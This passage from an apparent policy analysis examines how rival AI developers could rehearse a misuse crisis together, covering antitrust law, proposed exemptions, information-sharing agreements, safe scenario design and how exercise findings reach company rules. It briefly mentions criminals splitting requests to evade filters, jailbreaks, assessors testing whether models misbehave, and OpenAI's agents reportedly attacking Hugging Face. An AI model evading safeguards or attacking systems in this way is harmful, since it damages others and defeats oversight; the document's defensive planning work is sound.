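AI developers lack most of these conditions. The FAA can credibly promise pilots leniency because it is the agency that would otherwise punish them. No American agency could make the same promise to an AI developer, which may face the Federal Trade Commission, fifty state attorneys general, foreign governments and its own customers. Congress could pass a law to protect what developers disclose, as it did in 2005 for safety reports that hospitals share with specialist bodies. Anonymity would also be harder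 to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands by deleting a name, but anyone in the industry could guess which of half a dozen developers had an unusual incident. Pilots who report also protect their own licences, whereas an engineer at an AI developer gains nothing personally and may be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

The nuclear comparison is also weak because most American power companies in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer who admitted a fault didn't lose customers to the listener's company. A and B compete for the same customers. They do share the nuclear companies' fear that one company's disaster could bring new laws for all of them, and this is probably the best motive for candour that organisers can use.

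### Rules for the room

Organisers usually begin with a non-attribution rule, such as the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This protects a developer from journalists and regulators, though the rule doesn't bind a court. It also gives no protection from the rival developer, whose staff heard the remark and know who made it. Inviting more developers doesn't help with that and gives more people the chance to leak.

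A no-fault rule has a similar gap. The facilitator can ask players not to blame one another, but can't control how A's vice-president reacts on hearing about the admission later. A senior executive at each company could sign a promise beforehand that the company won't punish anyone for what they say, but this wouldn't protect players from prosecution.

A neutral facilitator can hear from each company privately and tell the group only what they have in common, for example that both rely on filters that read one message at a time. This works only if the facilitator has no stake in the answer, which is rarer than it sounds. Irregular was well placed to compare several developers' failures in 2026, but its own test environment had caused them, and the developers were its customers. A court can also demand a facilitator's notes.

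Fictional companies let people speak without admitting anything, but whatever makes the fiction safer for one developer makes it less informative for the other. For example, A's team can play an invented developer called Delta that has A's own weaknesses. This protects A only if B's staff don't guess the connection, in which case they don't learn that A has those weaknesses.

Players can be better protected if each secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads, and answers truthfully on tails. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed a similar method in 1965. Suppose the question is whether your company would delay a warning to protect its reputation, and eight of ten players say yes. About five would have said yes because of the coin, so about three of the other five said yes truthfully, which suggests that 60% of the group think their company would delay. Nobody can tell whether a particular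 yes came from the player or the coin. A no must be the player's real view, but a player is unlikely to get into trouble for saying that their company would warn people promptly. With only ten players, the estimate could easily be 25 percentage points too high or too low, and mixing the two teams' answers hides whether the doubters work for A or B.

Reciprocity deals with free riding more directly. Each company gives the facilitator a sealed envelope describing one real weakness, and the facilitator passes the envelopes on only if both have arrived. In the earlier example, A then gains $1 million if B takes part and loses nothing if B doesn't, so A should take part. But B can put something trivial or false in its envelope, which is Ziv's problem again, so the facilitator would need to check the contents.

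An outside assessor may soon be able to compare each envelope with the company's own records before passing it on. In the week California sued, OpenAI said it had signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs, and can talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They test whether OpenAI's models behave and whether its safeguards would catch misbehavior, so their work mostly doesn't cover criminal customers. But an assessor with this kind of access at both A and B could also check the envelopes. Both companies would have to agree to this use of its access, and a company with something to hide in its records would probably refuse.

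## What may competing developers tell each other?

Competition law, trade secrets, government secrecy and the danger of helping a criminal all limit what a developer may tell a rival, even when it wants to be frank. A and B could still rehearse most of the week in which the police warn them about the group. The limits matter most when they discuss whether B will delay its next release, and A's own release decision depended on what it believed B would do.

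### Threat data and release dates

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal regardless of their effects. For most other agreements, they apply the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

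Suppose developer A tells rival developer B which payment card a suspicious customer used, and B blocks it. Neither company has given up anything it competes on, so a court would find little harm to competition. Now suppose A tells B that it will hold its next model until March, and B promises to do the same. Customers wait longer for better products, and neither company has to worry about losing them to the other. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction of output even if the companies' motive was safety. The firm says a court would view a promise to fund safety research together very differently if each company set its own timetable.

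Safety is a weak defence in these cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and only Congress can make exceptions. If A and B agreed to delay their models because competition was making the models unsafe, they would be making nearly the same argument.

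An exercise that led each company to expect the other to delay, and to know that the other expected the same, would produce something close to what antitrust lawyers call an agreement. Yet this shared expectation is the best theoretical reason to rehearse together. American courts can infer an agreement without a signed contract when competitors exchange plans and then act alike. One company may lawfully notice that another is careful and take that into account, but it should not tell the other "we'll wait if you will".

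European law is at least as strict. It covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission thinks an exchange of information can be enough for a case. The law firm was writing about pricing software, but the principle is general. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which representatives of five Dutch mobile phone operators had met once and discussed cutting their payments to dealers. It ruled that a single meeting could be enough, and that courts should presume that companies still competing in the market use what they heard, unless the companies prove otherwise. The same reasoning could apply to a one-day exercise. A company can defend a restriction by showing that consumers benefit from it, but it has to judge for itself whether it qualifies for this defense. The Commission doesn't seem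 to have published any guidance on AI safety cooperation.

### Asking the government first

American companies had the same worry about sharing information on hacking a decade ago, when lawyers were advising them not to tell competitors about attacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* presents this as the model for AI. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement covered technical information, such as attack signatures and ways to block attacks, but not prices, output, customers or business plans. By analogy, A can probably share the pattern of the group's requests safely, but not the date of its next release.

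The agencies also had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, dating from 2000. They withdrew these in late 2024 and are now working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Neither the replacement nor a separate statement on AI safety seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026.

A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review. The company describes its plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that the answers often take months, which is too slow when a jailbreak is spreading. The procedure suits an exercise much better, because A and B will need months to plan one anyway and can describe the agenda, the guest list and the forbidden subjects precisely.

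Asking the department for its view has drawbacks. The department publishes its reply along with the request, so other rivals and their lawyers could read the plan. The reply also doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Lawsuits are a real risk, since The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new one over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow down.

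Whether developers need antitrust waivers to coordinate became a public dispute in September 2026. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that some useful coordination would need the government's help, perhaps through "waivers of antitrust restrictions". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the request as narrow but says lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies resisted it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that within days Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had been going on for several weeks.

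Amodei and Lehane may not disagree. Amodei was writing about companies agreeing how fast to develop their models, while Lehane's talks seem to have been about safety work, not a slowdown. Lehane was also unlikely to call conversations illegal when they were already under way. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

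FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made the "moat-digging" remark because he suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep smaller ones out. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation, but promised that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

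On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers to the same question from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

None of these people suggested that it would be illegal for A to warn B about a criminal, but the companies' lawyers may still be cautious. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust worries had made its members careful even about discussing how to spot distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of someone else's model. They hadn't discussed how to counter it. Just Security's contributors, who helped the sponsors with the bill they recommend, use this as evidence that the law needs changing. They concede that competition and personal rivalries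 may also keep companies apart. A company that doesn't want to talk can use its lawyers' warnings as an excuse.

The exercise could test this by including the lawyers as players, since A's staff would probably ask them before phoning B in a real crisis. If A's lawyers take nine simulated hours to approve one sentence about a payment card, the companies can remove that delay by agreeing on the wording in advance.

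### A narrow exemption

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would protect companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information or help one another in good faith for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with certain AI risks. Other purposes may make up only an insubstantial part of this cooperation.

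Of the six risks the bill lists, the two that best fit misuse are a model substantially helping someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and a model causing serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The other four are theft or copying of models by countries such as China and Russia, loss of human control, AI dangerously improving itself, and weak protection against unauthorised access. The plot in A and B's scenario would probably be on the list whether it turned out to involve malware or a pathogen. A large fraud probably wouldn't be, regardless of how many people lost their savings.

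The bill doesn't mention exercises, but it covers sharing for the purpose of "analyzing" or "preventing" a listed risk, which seems broad enough for an exercise. It would also allow companies such as A and B to agree to delay or limit a release, provided they first send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

Several conditions might still make a cautious lawyer hesitate. The exemption is a defence, so a company that was sued would have to prove its good faith and exclusive purpose in court. It would need internal controls to limit other uses of what it heard, and would lose the exemption if it used the information for anything other than safety. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal, and the Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

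The exclusive-purpose test could also affect who attends. A meeting of abuse investigators is easier to defend than one that includes the heads of product, whose job is to compete with the other company. But at many companies the head of product has a large say in whether a release goes ahead, so B's head of product is the person A would most like to watch. The bill also covers only antitrust, so notes of the exercise could still be subpoenaed, a risk that already worries A's lawyers.

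The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google as a supporter of the bill. In late July, the bill was with the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. The sponsors have also tried a quicker route through the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, and Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, likewise described the proposal as folded into it in September. Congress was still negotiating the final version in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, and it is unclear whether the exemption is still included.

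### The law on cyber threats

The bill copies an older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The 2014 statement had reassured companies only about action by the federal agencies, so 20 months later Congress passed a law that also covered private lawsuits. Under the 2015 law, companies can exchange information about cyber threats and defences for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law, and they get other protection from liability.

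This would help A and B if the criminals were writing malware, but not if they were growing a pathogen. The police in the scenario don't know which it is, so on Monday morning A's lawyers wouldn't know whether the Act applied.

They would also have to check that the Act is still in force. Congress wrote it to expire on 30 September 2025 and has since extended it for short periods, letting it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension runs to 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep that provision, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee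 responsible, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Both measures may therefore depend on one defence bill, and A and B can't count on either for an exercise in the new year.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed

Without waiting for Congress, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 that lets them exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI piloted it. Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member, so the agreement would be little help if criminals moved to one of their models. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

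A company that receives information may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For instance, it may test its own model, repair its filters, or prepare plans for a particular kind of incident. The last purpose is the closest the agreement comes to permitting a joint exercise. If company A tells company B about a jailbreak, B could use the information to rehearse its response. But the agreement's categories don't include how A would respond, so A would have to volunteer that under some other arrangement.

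The list of permitted uses is less clear about what a company may conclude about its rival. Suppose A learns through the Forum that a certain trick defeats B's filters. A may use this to improve its own filters. Could A also treat it as evidence that B lacks comparable safeguards, and then relax its own under a marginal-risk clause like OpenAI's? One permitted use is informing internal policies "directly related to AI safety and security", and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that covers relaxing safeguards. If B's lawyers thought A might use the information that way, they would have good reason to share less.

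The Forum calls the first year's results promising and says that what members shared led to concrete improvements in safety and security at their companies. Members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, and the Forum used shared material to develop test data and advice on prompts that could serve either legitimate science or an attack. The Forum is reporting on its own members, and no outsider seems to have checked its account. The account doesn't include the number of items shared or an example of an attack that sharing prevented, and it doesn't show whether members now judge each other's models more accurately.

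### Scenarios that are dangerous to write

Antitrust law doesn't stop A from telling B how the criminals might make a pathogen, but A still shouldn't. To make the group's split-up requests convincing, somebody at A or B would have to write out the pieces and show how they fit together. That document would be more dangerous than any one of the four accounts, and every player would have a copy.

Public health planners avoid this by inventing the disease. In Clade X, an exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran in 2018, former officials and other experts played the US president's advisers during a pandemic of a fictional engineered virus. They needed to know how fast it spread and how many people it killed, but not how anybody had made it. A and B could do much the same with an inject in which two biologists have read the conversations and think the model's answers saved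 the group about six months.

That inject removes one of the hardest decisions from the exercise. In reality, A's reviewers would have to work out from four dull conversations whether the requests are dangerous, and they may be better or worse at this than B's. If the inject settles the question, neither company learns about this difference.

Organisers could run part of the exercise with a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Reviewers could read a few hundred invented conversations in which four customers are trying to reconstruct the secret recipe of a soft drink, to see how long they take to link the four. This would test whether reviewers notice people cooperating, but not whether they recognise alarming biology. A small group of specialists from each company would have to examine that material separately, without taking copies home.

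Cyber scenarios are easier to write safely. The script can use a software flaw that the manufacturer has already fixed, though criminals still exploit such flaws on computers that haven't been updated. Players can watch a recording of a jailbreak's result without seeing the prompt.

Companies can also compare evidence without revealing its contents. Just Security reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested that developers exchange "hashed prompts" to catch distillation. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and recovering a long text from its code is practically impossible. If A sends B the codes for the group's requests, B can check whether anyone sent B's model the same text, without reading what A's customers wrote. But changing a single comma produces a completely different code, so the method only catches requests that are copied exactly.

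The after-action report needs the same care as the script, because it may amount to a list of attacks that the two companies failed to notice. The Frontier Model Forum plans to share some of its resources only privately because they are too hazardous to publish. A and B could keep one full copy of the report locked away and circulate a version that leaves out the weaknesses but keeps the procedures. No developer seems to have published rules for writing misuse scenarios safely, so each pair of companies would have to write its own.

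### Trade secrets and classified material

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and US law protects it only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that explains to a rival's team how its filters select conversations for human review may lose that protection unless it has a signed confidentiality agreement.

Hearing the explanation also creates a legal risk for B. If B's engineers hear it and B launches a similar filter a few months later, A could claim that B stole the idea, and B would have to show that its engineers were already working on it. B's lawyers may therefore prefer to keep the people who build B's filters out of the room, although they would understand the explanation best. The neutral facilitator could hear it instead and tell B only what A's filters catch.

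Government secrecy is harder to work around. Austin and Barsky's *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* describes an order of 2 June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to a new model before release. The order also calls for a classified process to decide which models warrant this access. If officials give A's cleared staff classified information about what A's model can do, those staff can't share it with B or even with most of their colleagues.

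Silence of this kind can also cause misperception. If A's vice-president says "I can't discuss that" only when there is a secret, B will learn that there is one and may guess wrongly what it is. The facilitator could ask both teams to give the same answer to every question about government briefings, even when they have had none. A government agency could also run a secret session for staff with security clearances, but those staff could not explain the lessons to the people who answer the phone at night.

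### What A can tell B

A cautious lawyer might sort what A's team knows as follows.

| What A knows | Who may hear it | What the exercise loses |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers the phone at night and what "suspend" means | B's team | Nothing |
| The card and the pattern of requests that the invented criminals use | B's team | Almost nothing, though in a real case privacy law may restrict what A can pass on |
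| The wording of a jailbreak that still works | The facilitator and a few specialists | The players can't see how easy it was |
| How A's filters work | The facilitator | B knows what the filters catch but can't judge how easily a criminal could get round them |
| Whether A held back a past release | The facilitator, who checks the records and gives B a yes or no | B doesn't hear A's reasons |
| How to make the pathogen | Nobody in the exercise | The reviewers can't practise recognising it |
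| What officials said in a secret briefing | Nobody without clearance | A may act on information it can't explain |
| When A will release its next model, and what might delay it | Nobody | B can't ask directly whether A will wait |

A facilitator can't make it any safer to share the information in the last row. According to Mayer Brown, US appeals courts in two recent cases about pricing software asked whether the software pooled competitors' private information. A facilitator who collected both companies' release plans and hinted at their contents would be doing much the same thing.

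The teams can still play through most of the simulated week under these limits. The journalist can call on Tuesday, and on Wednesday somebody can open an account with B using the card that A blocked. The teams can still discover that each was waiting for the other to call.

A decision about an invented release would lose more of its value as evidence. In the earlier calculation, seeing B's team delay an invented release raised A's estimate that B is careful from 0.3 to 0.39. A's lawyers would want the invented release to look nothing like B's next real one. That would make it easier for a careless team to choose delay, so suppose it does so with probability 0.75 instead of 0.6. A's estimate then rises only to 0.34 (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.525)), less than half the earlier increase, which was already small.

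Past releases are a better subject than current or future plans. The guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024 treated old information as less worrying than current operations and future plans, and antitrust lawyers generally still do. Letting A choose a past release and checking B's records for a delay raised A's estimate to 0.66, so this evidence is both stronger and easier to clear with the lawyers. It can still go out of date. B may have replaced its chief executive since then, or its lead over A may have shrunk from a year to a week, leaving it less room to delay.

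## How do exercise results reach company rules and public policy?

Suppose A and B have run their exercise with the lawyers as players. A's engineer on duty was ready to tell B about the blocked payment card at ten in the morning, but A's general counsel didn't approve the message until seven that evening, after the group had opened accounts with B. Everybody in the room agrees that this mustn't happen in a real crisis, but preventing it depends on what people at A do over the next few months.

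### From the debrief to the duty manual

The note taker records only that A took nine hours to call B. The evaluators then learn that A has no written rule on contacting competitors, that the engineer assumed he needed the general counsel's approval, and that the general counsel was on a plane. The after-action report therefore recommends that A's lawyers approve standard wording in advance. The head of A's abuse team has 60 days to make this correction. She gets the lawyers to agree on the wording and adds it to the manual that engineers on duty use. Three months later, at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the facilitator sends the engineer on duty an unannounced, invented warning. If he reaches B within the hour, the finding has changed what A does.

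Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, studied why American emergency services rarely get this far. They read official reports on large emergencies and spent a day with eleven senior incident managers, who between them had worked on the Oklahoma City bombing, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. The managers named problems that also recurred in the reports, such as agencies setting up rival command posts. Donahue and Tuohy described learning as a series of steps (identify the lesson, find its cause, devise a new procedure, practise it, make it routine) and found weaknesses at every step. They read the reports informally and left out reports on exercises, so the study can't show how often lessons fail. The managers' explanations are still useful, and several would apply to A and B.

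Findings often lose their meaning in the written report because agencies fear blame and remove the details that would let anyone act. A's lawyers, already worried about subpoenas, might turn the nine-hour wait into "participants identified opportunities to improve communication". Agencies also tend to write separate reports that contradict one another. A might blame B for not answering the phone, while B blames A's lawyers.

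The managers thought that practice was neglected most. One admitted that writing reports made his agency feel it had learned something even though nobody had trained on the new procedure. Under stress, people went back to their old habits. Exercises also reached only the people on shift that day, and agencies sent different people each time. The engineer who made the 3 a.m. call in A's drill may be on holiday when the police ring about a real case. Agencies mostly followed up by noticing that things seemed better, so they didn't discover that they had failed to learn a lesson until the next disaster struck.

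These losses add up. If, to use invented numbers, a finding has an independent 80% chance of getting through each of the five steps, it gets through all of them 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the new procedure works only when both companies adopt it, and each independently has that 33% chance, both succeed about 11% of the time. A and B could improve on this by keeping one list of corrections and checking each other's progress, since a company that missed its deadline would then have to explain itself to a competitor.

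Some lessons spread quickly. Within eighteen months of the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, police across the United States had changed how they respond to a gunman. Managers said this happened because frightened parents were watching, the local police admitted that they had handled it wrongly, and every department received the new procedure through an existing network. Firefighters took five years, and many deaths, to set up the rapid intervention teams that many of them already knew they needed. "Change decisions are driven by politics and scrutiny, not rational analysis," one manager said. A private exercise between A and B would not create pressure from frightened parents, and its lessons would compete with other work, such as the product release that the head of A's abuse team has to prepare for.

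### What the electricity industry did with its findings

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the power grid, has run an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. Over two days, utilities respond from their own sites to simulated cyber and physical attacks, while chief executives and senior officials hold a separate tabletop exercise. About 75 organisations took part in the first round and more than 500 in 2019. NERC publishes a report with recommendations after each round, so outsiders can follow some findings over several years.

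The 2015 GridEx exercise raised the question of who would help a utility whose cyber staff were overwhelmed. The next year, the electricity industry's council of chief executives set up a scheme for utilities to lend one another specialists, much as they had long lent repair crews after storms. The industry credits the scheme to both the exercises and real attacks abroad. It is hard to say how much GridEx contributed, because hackers blacked out part of Ukraine in December 2015, a month after the exercise.

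Other findings came up in several rounds, such as the question of how control rooms would talk to one another if the phone network failed. This doesn't necessarily mean that the utilities ignored the problem, because telephone companies own much of the equipment. A and B would face a similar problem if their exercise showed that criminals were moving to a downloadable model that neither company controls.

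NERC drafts mandatory standards for federal regulators to approve and can fine utilities that break them. But a GridEx recommendation doesn't automatically become a standard, and NERC keeps the unit that runs the exercise separate from its enforcement staff so that utilities aren't afraid to perform poorly. The public reports describe what the industry decided to work on but don't identify which utility made which mistake, so readers can't tell whether a particular utility fixed its own faults.

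### The CISA playbook

CISA planned from the start to turn the lessons from its two AI exercises in 2024 into a playbook. It published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, seven months after the first exercise. This was quick for a government plan. The Department of Homeland Security tested a draft national plan for cyber incidents in its Cyber Storm exercise in September 2010, but the final version is dated December 2016.

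The playbook gave companies checklists for telling CISA about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and explained what the agency would do with the information and how the law protected it. Sharing was voluntary, and CISA's (2025) release notice says the processes can help protect organisations "if adopted". The exercise's influence on the playbook is well documented because companies tested the draft. However, there seems to be no public list of companies that adopted the processes, so the playbook's effect on company behaviour is not well documented. The legal protection has also become less certain, since the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats has lapsed twice.

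According to Cybersecurity Dive, the unit that produced the playbook soon went from more than 100 support contractors to about ten, when a contract ran out in July 2025. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that by May 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its workforce and had never replaced its chief AI officer. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with. CISA had claimed knowing whom to call as one of the main benefits of the first exercise, but for some companies that benefit seems to have lasted less than two years. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* found organisations turning to industry alliances and consultants instead.

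CISA is now rebuilding. It has added more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more in the coming months, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In its new strategy, it promises to review core services and modernize its exercises, ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* reports. Neither change shows whether companies still use the playbook, and it isn't publicly clear whether anybody opened it when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Any contact list A and B produce will probably decay in the same way unless someone is assigned to call the numbers.

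### Dark Winter

Dark Winter is the best-known biosecurity exercise about a deliberate attack. In June 2001, a Johns Hopkins University centre and three other organisations had former officials play the US National Security Council in a scenario where terrorists had released smallpox in three states. The former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine for the country and soon ran short.

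Nunn described the exercise to a House subcommittee the following month, so its lessons reached Congress. The government's order of 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine in November 2001 might well have been just as large without Dark Winter, although people often credit the exercise with the decision to build a stockpile for the whole population. The government had already ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise, and the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 had just killed five people when it placed the larger order. Still, Vice-President Dick Cheney reportedly watched a video of Dark Winter soon after 11 September, which may have made the danger more vivid to him.

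The stronger objection to Dark Winter is that its planners assumed each infected person would infect ten others, when several published estimates were between three and six. At ten, one case leads to 100 new cases two rounds of infection later, and at five it leads to 25. A vaccine shortage matters much more in the faster outbreak, so the planners' assumption helped persuade the players that the country needed more vaccine. Someone who writes a scenario about AI misuse makes the same kind of choice when deciding how much a model helps the criminals.

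Dramatic scenarios can also draw attention away from common dangers. The incident managers told Donahue and Tuohy that, after 2001, federal money and required exercises focused on terrorism while they still struggled with ordinary disasters. If Congress learned about AI misuse only from exercises about pathogens, it might neglect fraud.

Exercises have a more direct route to legislation when serving lawmakers take part. Susan Brooks, then a member of the US House, took part in the Clade X pandemic exercise in May 2018, and two months later she introduced a bill to renew the main US law on preparing for health emergencies. But she had worked on biodefence for years, and the law was due for renewal anyway.

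### Where a finding could go in late 2026

Two findings from A and B's exercise show how well the available routes work. One is the nine-hour wait. The other is that A's filters miss customers who split up their requests.

The quickest route is through A's safety framework, because A can change it without outside approval. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and explain any important change within 30 days, though they don't have to mention an exercise that prompted it. New York's law on frontier models takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has one too. These laws require developers to report real incidents, but not ones invented for an exercise.

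On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No one can enforce it in court. The reported commitments don't include exercises, so an exercise's findings would matter under the accord only if an auditor asked about them.

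The FRONTIER Act would be stronger. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would make developers of the most capable models write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. It would also replace state laws on frontier safety with federal rules. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and require wider reporting of incidents. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, so her version may have better prospects in January. Senator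 Mark Warner's bill, also described in the roundup, includes only a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

The government has also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers, under Trump's June executive order. An official quoted in Gold (2026), *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, said it should stop companies from duplicating work on the same flaws and get the real ones fixed. The White House wouldn't say which companies belong. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run the clearinghouse, participation is voluntary, and it shares flaws through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University.

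| Route | The nine-hour wait | The filter weakness | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's safety framework | Unlikely, since it belongs in A's duty manual | Yes, as a safeguard to improve | A's staff and board, and the public if the published text changes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Perhaps, as general advice on contacting other companies | Yes, as a vulnerability | Member companies, and the public if the Forum publishes advice |
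| White House Accord | Only if the auditor examines emergency procedures | Only if the auditor examines misuse safeguards | The auditor and a committee of A's board |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | Perhaps, in the risk plan | Probably, in the risk plan | The verification organisation, and the public for whatever A must publish |
| State laws | Perhaps, through the published framework | Yes, through the published framework | The public, and state officials if a real incident follows |
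| Gold Eagle | No | No, unless the cause is a flaw in widely used software | Government and industry engineers, then the software's maker |

None of these routes seems to require a developer to report what it learned from a rehearsal, and most take information from one company at a time. The most useful thing A and B could discover is that each was waiting for the other to call, and neither can report that fully without describing the other. Both companies could report it to the Forum. They could also report it to a verification organisation or outside assessor that works with both, if its contracts allow it to combine what they tell it.

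Amodei's proposals would give such assessors more access. In September he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that within hours Altman accepted the idea of evaluators with "employee-like access", and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei wanted Congress to require the evaluators, along with risk assessments and independent audits. He also wanted the government to be able to halt training or releases, and companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. An evaluator working inside A could check whether the duty manual had changed, the step that incident managers say their agencies skip.

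### Practical knowledge or lobbying?

People who favour exercises for lawmakers argue that a few hours of making decisions teaches lawmakers things that a briefing doesn't. The European officials who played ministers in 2026 discovered that nobody had agreed what counts as a national crisis, which is much easier to settle before one starts. According to Lau and colleagues, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems fail by assessing the causes and advising Congress. Its members are an obvious group to invite. They could play themselves alongside staff from A and B, and would learn which questions the companies can answer on the first day and which take a week.

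Critics worry that companies will use scenarios to get the rules they want. Their best evidence is the private "day after" planning at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which summarises the original Axios report, the planners think Congress won't pass new rules now but want to influence the laws it considers after a catastrophe. Retellings differ on the timing. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes educating Congress after an incident, while Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* describes preparing to brief it before angry lawmakers write the rules.

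Lawmakers act fast when voters are frightened, as the police did after Columbine, and they will use whatever proposals are ready. If the only people who have thought about the first week after an attack work at AI companies, Congress needs to hear from them. But the company whose model the criminals used would be explaining the attack to the people deciding its punishment. It would have a strong incentive to blame the disaster on somebody else's model, or on open-weight models in general. Since the companies haven't published their scenarios, lawmakers couldn't tell which conclusions came from the planning and which were already company policy.

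David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made the broader charge in response to Amodei's November essay. He called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to benefit the industry they regulate. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, he argues that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The cost argument is correct but limited. If a year of audits cost $10 million, an invented figure, a company earning $20 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, and one earning $50 million would spend 20%.

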